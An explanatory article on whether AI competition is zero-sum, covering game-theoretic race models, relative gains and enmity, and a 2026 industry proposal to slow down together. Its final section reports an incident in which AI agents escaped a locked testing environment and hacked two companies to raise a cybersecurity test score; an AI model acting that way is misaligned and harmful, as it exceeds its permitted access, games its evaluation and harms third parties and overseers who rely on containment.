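# Is AI competition zero-sum? How the gains and losses divide between nations and firms

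## What makes a competition zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses always add up to zero, so one player can gain only what others lose. Poker for money is an example, because the winners' money comes from the losers. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. People now often use it to describe the competition over artificial intelligence (AI), both between the United States and China and among the few companies that build the most capable models.

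Two players in a zero-sum game have nothing to negotiate about, because any agreement that helps one hurts the other by the same amount. A government that sees AI competition as zero-sum therefore has no reason to accept a safety rule that its rival also wants. If the two sides share some gains, or could suffer the same disaster, they have a reason to negotiate, and the outcome depends largely on how each weighs its own results against the other's.

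### Gains, losses and who gets them

Game theorists describe a situation by listing its players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player overall. For an AI company, it might reflect profit, reputation and the chance that a badly tested system does serious harm. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice, so players who reach one tend to stay there even if they dislike the outcome.

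A game is zero-sum if the players' gains and losses cancel in every outcome. A contest over a fixed total works the same way, since three points of market share for one firm are three points lost to the others. In most real situations, the total varies with the outcome. An outcome is positive-sum if total gains exceed total losses, and negative-sum if losses exceed gains, as in a disaster that harms every player. The same game can have both kinds of outcome, and AI probably does, since it might bring cheaper medicine and might also bring a system that nobody can control.

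Some parties can lose even when the total is positive. Suppose a new AI model raises its developer's profits by 10 and cuts a competitor's by 3, for a total of +7. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, so the new model isn't one. It would become one if the developer gave the competitor 4 of its 10, leaving the developer with a gain of 6 and the competitor with a gain of 1. That transfer is a side payment, which is money, access or another benefit given to a party so that it gains from an agreement it would otherwise reject. A large total makes side payments possible, but the parties that gain may still choose not to make them.

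Even when both sides gain from a bargain, they can fight over how to split the gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist for students of international relations, compares disputes between states to two people dividing a dollar. Each extra cent for one leaves a cent less for the other, so the essay treats all gains from a bargain as relative. It counts the 1993 border agreement between China and India as a loss for India, which settled for less than it wanted, regardless of any later goodwill. This view seems right about the split but too strong about the bargain as a whole. Two states that avoid a war by settling a dispute are both better off than they would be without a settlement. A positive-sum negotiation still includes a zero-sum dispute over the terms, and that dispute can make the negotiation fail.

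### Three small games

Three standard games cover most of what people say about AI races. In each table below, two players, either companies or countries, choose to take care (test a system fully and release it late) or to race (release it as soon as it works). The numbers rank each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with player A's number first.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B takes care | B races |
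|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose defecting means racing and cooperating means taking care. If B takes care, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by taking care. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each instead of 3. Two AI companies would face this dilemma if the first to release took most of the customers, but two hasty releases left them sharing the market with products that neither company trusted.

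Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can encourage cooperation. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* uses a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 3 under mutual cooperation and 15 under mutual defection, so players who expect to keep meeting have a reason to cooperate. The essay's caveat, which matters for AI, is that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Such a game may have no second round in which to punish a player who defects.

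Stag hunt:

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. With two players, each does best by making the same choice as the other, so the outcome depends on trust. If the choice is between taking care and racing, both players taking care and both racing are Nash equilibria. An AI company would be in a stag hunt if it preferred every company to test thoroughly, perhaps because one bad accident would bring regulators down on the whole industry, but was unwilling to be the only one waiting.

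A game may end badly even when all the players share the same first choice. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, listed reasons why this can happen in a stag hunt. The other hunter might misunderstand the situation, lack the self-control to ignore a passing rabbit, or suspect a third member of the group. Voicing these doubts makes the problem worse, because a hunter who does so seems about to leave.

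Chicken:

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) illustrates the game of Chicken with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive toward a cliff. The first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves, both die. The Nash equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player races and the other gives way. For AI, this would mean that racing together is so dangerous that if one side races, the other would rather lose than race too. The side that convinces the other it will never slow down wins, so both have a reason to look reckless.

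These games differ only slightly. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the stag hunt turns it into the prisoner's dilemma, and swapping the 1s and 2s in the prisoner's dilemma turns it into chicken. None of them is zero-sum, because in each one both players prefer mutual care to mutual racing. In a zero-sum game, any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other.

Filling in a table also means considering all four outcomes, which rivals sometimes forget to do. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after considering what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, but didn't consider the possibility that neither would.

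### Relative gains and the security dilemma

The tables don't specify what their numbers measure. From the late 1980s, political scientists argued over whether states care about absolute gains, measured against their own starting point, or relative gains, measured against a rival's gains. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states care about relative gains because no world government protects them from one another, so each has to worry about its strength compared with the others'. He held that a state will turn down a bargain that would leave it much better off if it expects its partner to gain even more.

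Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that this ignores what happens if the state refuses to cooperate. A state that faces certain destruction by an enemy will join an ally who stands to gain far more from the alliance, though it may resent this. Relative gains matter less to a state when the alternative to cooperating is ruin, which is one of the outcomes people fear from AI.

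Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains get in the way of cooperation between two states. They matter much less if the underlying game isn't already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. To see why the number of competitors matters, suppose a bargain gives a state 1 and its partner 2, and the state judges the bargain purely by its own gain minus the average gain of its rivals. If the partner is its only rival, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, and the state refuses. If the partner is one of five rivals and the other four get nothing, the average is 0.4 and the result is +0.6. The state then accepts, because it gains more than four of its five rivals.

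Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas earlier writers had attributed it to differences in what states want. Economists similarly assume that a monopolist and a shopkeeper with a hundred competitors both want profit, though the two set prices very differently. A state that cares only about its own welfare may watch a rival's gains closely if the rival could use them to attack, and ignore them if it couldn't. This matters for policy because it's often easier to change a state's situation than what it wants.

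The argument was never fully settled. When Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the hard part of the problem and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows. For AI, much depends on whether the United States and China are so far ahead that they can ignore everyone else. If they are, Snidal's pessimistic two-state case applies.

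Relative gains can also matter to players who wish each other no harm. Jervis used the term "security dilemma" to describe how many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. The problem is acute in AI because the same skill at finding software flaws can be used to repair one's own networks or to break into someone else's.

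Jervis thought the strongest driver of the dilemma is how much a side loses if it cooperates and the other cheats. A hunter who will starve without a meal today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he loves venison and trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait to see what the others do. Likewise, a state that could survive being cheated can risk trusting others, and it will then look less threatening to its neighbours. Jervis also thought cooperation is more likely when mutual cooperation is more rewarding, cheating brings smaller gains, mutual defection is more harmful, and each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate.

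### Putting a number on rivalry

A single number can carry the idea of relative gains into the tables. Let $x_i$ be what player $i$ gets for itself, with the risk of disaster already counted in. Let ψ, the rivalry weight, be how much the player subtracts from its own payoff for each unit its rival gets. The payoff that guides its choice is then

$$U_i = x_i - \psi x_j.$$

At ψ = 0 the player is indifferent to how its rival does. At ψ = 1 it minds a rival's gain exactly as much as it values its own. If both players have the same ψ, their payoffs add up to

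$$U_i + U_j = (x_i - \psi x_j) + (x_j - \psi x_i) = (1-\psi)(x_i + x_j).$$

When ψ = 1, this is zero for any values of $x_i$ and $x_j$. So two players who care only about the gap between them are in a zero-sum game, even if what they are competing over could make both rich or ruin both.

To see the weight at work, take the stag hunt table again and read its numbers as amounts. Each player gets 4 if both take care and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3 against 1 for its careful rival. Applying three values of ψ gives these payoffs:

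| Outcome | ψ = 0 | ψ = 1/2 | ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| One races alone (racer first) | 3, 1 | 2.5, −0.5 | 2, −2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

At ψ = 0 this is a stag hunt. Against a careful rival, taking care earns 4 and racing earns 3. As ψ rises, these payoffs become 4 − 4ψ and 3 − ψ, so racing is better once ψ exceeds 1/3. Against a rival who races, racing earns 2 − 2ψ and taking care earns 1 − 3ψ, so racing is better at any ψ in this range. When ψ is between 1/3 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual care, which is worth 4(1 − ψ) to each, to mutual racing, which is worth 2(1 − ψ). At ψ = 1, mutual care and mutual racing are both worth zero, and players gain only by being ahead.

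The players have the same technology, profits and dangers in every column, and the columns differ only in how much each player minds the other's gain.

Rivalry makes cooperation harder even well below the threshold, because each player needs more trust in the other. With these numbers, a player should take care only if it thinks the chance that its rival will take care is at least (1 + ψ)/(2 − 2ψ). That is 50% when ψ is 0, 75% when ψ is 0.2, and 100% when ψ is 1/3. One rivalrous player is enough to make both race. If A's weight is above 1/3 and B's is zero, A races whatever B does, so B's best reply is to race too.

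The threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual care were worth 10 to each player instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, racing would become the better choice only above ψ = 7/9. When the shared prize is big enough, care can remain the better choice despite a lot of ill will, which fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less where the starting game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

Grieco proposed a similar formula, which subtracts from a state's own gain a multiple $k$ of the amount by which its partner gains more. Rescaled, it is the formula above with ψ = k/(1 + k), so a $k$ of 0.5 corresponds to the threshold of 1/3, and ψ approaches 1 only as $k$ grows without limit. Lieshout applied it to a bargain that gives a state 25 and its partner 60. With $k$ at 0.7, the state's payoff is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout used this against Grieco,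 whose written argument was that such a state would refuse. The example also shows that a bargain is possible even when a state has a fairly strong dislike of falling behind.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use the same form for AI in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) They write a nation's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, and call ψ the rivalry coefficient. They assume that alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, slows capability growth, so a nation that pauses alone falls behind. Each nation therefore cuts alignment work to the minimum, below the level that would be best for the world, and Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma.

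Their formula doesn't produce one by itself. In it, more capability raises a nation's payoff even at ψ = 0, so the race doesn't depend on rivalry. And if both nations gain capability equally, both payoffs rise as long as ψ is below 1, which means that neither would want a mutual pause. The dilemma needs a further cost: the danger from systems that people can't check. Catalini and colleagues do describe that danger, but outside the formula, on the grounds that nations feel the threat of defeat at once and the threat of misaligned AI only later. That may well be how governments think. Leaving the danger out of the payoffs, though, assumes the answer to one of the main questions about them, and it is why $x_i$ above includes the risk of disaster. (The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has a related measure, enmity, for how bad a team finds a rival's success.)

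### A race to win or a stag to hunt

Many of the people with the most influence over AI call it a race. In July 2025 the US government published a plan titled "Winning the AI Race", and President Donald Trump said the same month that America had started the race and would win it. That spring, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had sent the government a proposal for keeping the country ahead of China. Babic and Wong also name Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for arguing that export controls are essential to slow China down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Vladimir Putin's line that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world" as typical of the zero-sum mentality that makes nations put speed before control. Someone could reasonably hold this view without being hostile. If a lead in AI did bring the power to rule, every country would have good reason to care a great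 deal about a rival's progress, as Powell's argument would predict.

Babic and Wong, who teach at the University of Hong Kong, think the situation is closer to a stag hunt. In a race, as they describe it, the runners want something that only one of them can have, and neither can stop the other from pursuing it. An AI model has the opposite properties. Its owner can shut people out, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, although the Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. One person's use of a model also barely reduces another's, which makes it what economists call a non-rival good. For the United States and China, the stag is partly avoiding shared mistakes, such as a crisis that grows because one side overestimates the threat from the other, and partly trade in AI products that benefits the public in both countries.

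The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from this premise. A game is a stag hunt because of the order of its payoffs, above all because a lone racer does worse than it would have done if both sides had been careful. The type of good doesn't determine that order. Two companies could use the same freely available idea and still be in a prisoner's dilemma over who sells a product first. Non-rival models can also be used to compete for rival goods. Copying a model takes nothing from its author, but customers, computer chips and electricity are limited, and only one of two countries can have the stronger army.

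The argument does establish that the total can grow, and some of the evidence supports it. The Diplomat's *The AI Superpower Rivalry* reports a Georgetown University count of 47,715 articles that Chinese and American researchers wrote together, against 18,400 for the next-largest pairing, with Britain. Published research is one of the clearest examples of a non-rival good. The same article predicts that many specialised AI systems will coexist without one design dominating. If so, there will be many markets and many winners. Its examples, from early 2025, show that companies were building different products, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because one company could still come to lead in all of them. The zero-sum view is strongest where there is a single, indivisible prize.

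How long a lead lasts matters as much as what it wins. Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI progress is continuous, with no finish line like the moon race's, and that the advantage of going first may soon fade. In the stag hunt, with ψ at zero and a careful player getting 1 when its rival races, taking care is worth it if the chance of the rival doing the same is at least 50%. A company that falls behind for six months and then catches up might be in that position. If the lead is permanent and the careful player gets −7 instead, the chance has to be at least 90%. The players are no more spiteful and mutual care is as good as before, but a player that wrongly trusts its rival loses more. The extreme case is a decisive advantage, a lead large and lasting enough for its holder to impose terms on everyone else.

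Whether a competition is zero-sum also depends on who an accident would harm. If it would harm only the careless developer, that developer alone bears the risk of racing, and its rival may profit from the accident. If it would harm everyone, both sides stand to lose, and so do people who had no part in the decision. Economists call the harm to those people an externality.

Two related models make the effect of a common disaster exact. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two developers each decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes most or all of the market. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on it and writes out what each side gets:

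$$\text{Leader} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Here $V$ is the value of a working AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, $S$ is the loser's share of the market, $D$ is the harm each player suffers from the disaster if it isn't safe, and $I$ is the leader's investment. Adding the two lines cancels $S$, because the loser's share affects only how the total is divided. Subtracting one line from the other cancels $D$, so a player with ψ = 1, who looks only at the difference, would ignore how bad the disaster is as long as the rival suffered it equally.

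Developers who feel no rivalry may still deploy a system when they expect to lose by it. A developer would rather lead than follow once $V$ exceeds $I/((1-2S)\pi)$, but expects to gain from leading only once $V$ exceeds $(I+(1-\pi)D)/((1-S)\pi)$. Both papers call the range between these two values the "Suicide Region". Suppose the chance of safety is 80%, a disaster costs each side 100, the investment is 10 and the loser gets nothing. The region then runs from 12.5 to 37.5. At a value of 20, the leader can expect to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each would rather be the one to deploy. If the loser's share rises above 40% and the danger stays the same, the region disappears, and neither developer wants to go first until the system is valuable enough to justify the risk.

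## A race for one prize: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The chance that a new system is safe, π, is fixed in the formulas for the leader and the follower above. Real developers can raise it by testing longer or lower it by rushing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes its results.

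In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

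The larger µ is, the more skill matters. A team can add at most 1 to its score by giving up safety, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 but little if they range from 0 to 10.

If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. After a disaster, everyone gets 0.

### What enmity measures

When one team succeeds, every team gets a payoff of 1 − e and the winner gets a further e, so e is the fraction of the winner's payoff that the other teams don't get. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins and have no reason to hurry, but if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

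Even at e = 1 the race isn't zero-sum. Two teams' payoffs add up to 2 − e if the AI works and to 0 if it doesn't, so a disaster still lowers their combined payoff by 1. The race would be zero-sum only at e = 2, when the loser gets −1 and would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster but leave them out, so all the dangerous races below are between rivals who would both gain from avoiding one.

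In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give two reasons why enmity can be high. The competitors may already be enemies, or the technology may bring so much power that losing is dangerous. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. They also think that even bitter rivals wouldn't be very careless in a race for a slightly better fighter jet.

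The rivalry weight ψ covers only the first reason. Suppose a rival's success would be worth 0.5 to a team and 1 to the rival. If ψ is 0, the team's e is 0.5. If ψ is 1/2, the team values that success at 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so its e is 1.

### How much safety each team chooses

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This could happen in practice because AI researchers know what resources they have but, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, may not know how hard the problem is or which approach will work.

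All the teams face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth e more than losing if the AI works, which has probability s, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

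$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 at e = 1, so the risk of disaster is 50%. At e = 0.5 safety is 1 and the risk is zero.

In the second case, which Armstrong and colleagues call private information, each team knows only its own capability, x. It then chooses

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1},$$

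again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful. A strong team will probably win anyway, so extra risk is likely to cost it something, while a weak team will seldom win and has little to lose by being reckless. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is x/2. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%. At e = 0.5 safety is x/1.5, which averages 4/9 for the winner, and the risk is 56%.

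With public information, every team knows every capability, and what matters is the gap Δ between the top two. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore accepts defeat as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s is no more than Δ/e. The leader takes as much safety as it can without tempting the second team to overtake:

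$$s_{\text{top}} = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

with the same maximum of 1. The gap between two teams averages 1/3 when µ = 1, so at e = 1 the risk is again 67%. At e = 0.5 the leader's safety is 2Δ, and any lead of 0.5 or more allows total safety. The average over all possible gaps is 58%, leaving a risk of 42%.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for a few other races:

| Teams | µ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
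|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real value of µ, so the percentages are useful only for comparing one race with another. Lower enmity reduces the risk wherever there is any, and it makes both teams better off on average. With two teams, µ = 1 and public information, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.44. If safety had stayed the same, the payoff would have risen only to 0.25, so most of the improvement comes from the safer race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses this version of the model to study profit-sharing, which might lower e.

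More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When teams have no information, adding rivals lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by taking a risk. When information is public, adding rivals tends to bring the top two teams closer together. The exception is when information is private and µ is large, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

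Later models also differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, provided that the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger comes from having a second competitor, and further competitors reduce recklessness.

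### Why knowing more can be worse

The no-information race is the safest in every row of the table. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether reducing safety would win the race or just make a likely victory more dangerous. Once teams know their own capability, weak ones reduce their safety, and strong ones can't raise theirs without letting weaker teams overtake them. At e = 1 and µ = 1, a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety of 0.5, the same as it would without information, and every other team chooses less.

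Learning about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk when the race is close or lower it when one team is far ahead. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, a leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.6 if it knows only its own capability. It cuts that to 0.2 if it can see that its rival is at 0.8, but takes every precaution if it sees that its rival is at 0.3.

As skill becomes more important (a higher µ), private information becomes safer relative to public information. With private information, a dangerous winner has to be a weak team, and a weak team can win only if every team is weak. For two teams, the chance of that falls with the square of µ. With public information, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in skill, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to µ. This is why, when e = 1, private information is safer at µ = 2, although the two are equally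 safe at µ = 1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this result depends heavily on an assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, which has two states, luck plays a part, and a number m sets how decisive a better score is:

$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}.$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the scores, and the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

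Races are generally safer when m is low, because cutting corners then only slightly improves the chance of winning. Public information also becomes safer than private information. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, this happens below m = 6, the value at which an advantage of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. Two states that know they are evenly matched have the most to gain from cutting corners if the slightest edge decides the race, and much less if luck may decide it. So Emery-Xu and colleagues favour openness early in a technology's development and consider it more dangerous near the end. They expect m to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, which describes many recent AI models fairly well.

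Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples show both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and America built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, revealed real Soviet progress when the two countries were close competitors, and it made the Americans hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

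Giving a rival your research is different from showing it how capable you are. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings about AI capabilities at once, all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. One lab's research would move every lab forward equally, so no lab could gain a lead. Level teams in the 2013 model, by contrast, can still get ahead by cutting safety, so they take no precautions at all. Gan notes that real releases fall short of full and immediate publication, because they come late and labs keep some of their research private.

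### The argument for staying ahead

With public information, a leader uses its whole lead to be more cautious. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows 20% safety, a lead of 0.3 allows 60% and a lead of 0.5 allows 100%. This result is the formal core of the argument that a responsible country or company should stay well ahead, since only a leader with time to spare can be careful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race.

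A longer lead can also help the team that is behind. The follower's expected payoff is (1 − e)Δ/e. At e = 0.5, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.8 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.4, which is a Pareto improvement, though the follower would still prefer to be in front. At e = 1, the follower gets nothing however long the lead is.

Halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. But a leader that gets ahead by holding its rival back may make that rival more hostile, which could cancel the gain in safety. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, safety stays at 40%.

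Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmity varied between teams, the leader's own enmity would not affect the result, because the follower's temptation to overtake limits how much safety the leader chooses. A leader with no enmity, 0.2 ahead of a follower whose e is 1, would still choose a safety level of only 20%. The argument therefore applies to any leader, responsible or not. A leader's character may matter a great deal for what it does with the AI afterwards, but the model ends when the AI works or fails.

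The argument also holds only if the follower can't cause a disaster of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found more risk in races where the loser runs dangerous tests too, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. With two teams, no information, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk in the original model is zero. Their formula gives 25% if the team with the highest score always wins and both teams' precautions count equally.

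In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let two states decide repeatedly. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment is safe at the highest level of knowledge. A state gets 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, which are the 2013 payoffs with 1 subtracted from each.

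If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology has little chance of winning, the follower waits. The race is then safer with a leader than with a tie, as in the 2013 model. But if enmity is high and the follower has a reasonable chance, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. The leader may then take more risk too, partly to finish before the follower causes a disaster. In that situation, "the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up" (*Safety Not Guaranteed*), because a state that has caught up can compete with a safer version. A modest lead over a desperate rival can therefore be more dangerous than no lead, though a rival that is very far behind may give up.

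These comparisons use the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so real states could face higher risk. Stafford and colleagues found the same patterns when an accident harms only the state that causes it. In their model, fear of a rival's victory is enough to make states reckless, whether or not an accident would harm them all.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also object to modelling decisions as one-off, because a developer then cannot stop in the hope that its rival will see this and stop too.

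### When safety research makes the race faster

In the 2013 model, reducing how much precautions slow a team down has the same effect as raising µ, because teams gain less by skipping precautions. A higher µ lowers the risk whenever it is above zero.

Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can also raise the total risk of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step behind. If deploying the most powerful available version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the follower waits. Above about 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk of deploying from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy instead of waiting, and the total risk would rise.

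Further safety research would help again, because the states would already be deploying and couldn't become any more reckless. For the same reason, safety research is more reliably useful between bitter enemies. Stafford and colleagues suggest that when rivals are milder, researchers might sometimes wait to share a small advance until they can make a large one, or work on making the less powerful version safer. This advice would be hard to follow, because researchers would need to know where the thresholds are, and the thresholds come from a model with invented numbers.

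Money can have a similar effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, still in a single decision. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk, the opposite of Polborn's earlier result. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk. Above a critical number of firms, the extra money raises the risk. In the 2013 model with public information, giving every team the same extra capability would not change the risk, because the gaps between teams would stay the same.

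Above that critical number, firms also race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. The same logic applies in the Suicide Region, and it could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, though a firm might also want rules that keep out new competitors.

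All these models assume that safety work slows development and that coming first is valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the first assumption for today's companies, noting that firms risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. The second assumption is less certain. According to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), firms may rush if the first to deploy gains an advantage, but they may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. In that case, too few firms enter the market, and the firm that goes first benefits the others.

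Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that if one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, however, when one lab slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound everyone.

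## The 2026 proposal by AI companies to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the leading AI companies to slow down together. Within hours, the heads of his main competitors said they agreed. They called the idea pacing, which means slowing the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The companies would give up some growth, and their users would wait longer for better models. If the delay prevented a disaster, everyone would benefit, including people who had never used an AI model.

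The idea is older than the essay. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push each company to be less careful even if every company preferred a careful industry. They thought companies would be more likely to cooperate if they trusted one another, shared the gains, lost little when a rival cheated, gained little by cheating themselves, and all stood to lose heavily if nobody cooperated. The list is close to the one Jervis drew up for states. The shared loss, which was hypothetical in 2019, became easier to imagine in July 2026.

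### From a break-in to an essay

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

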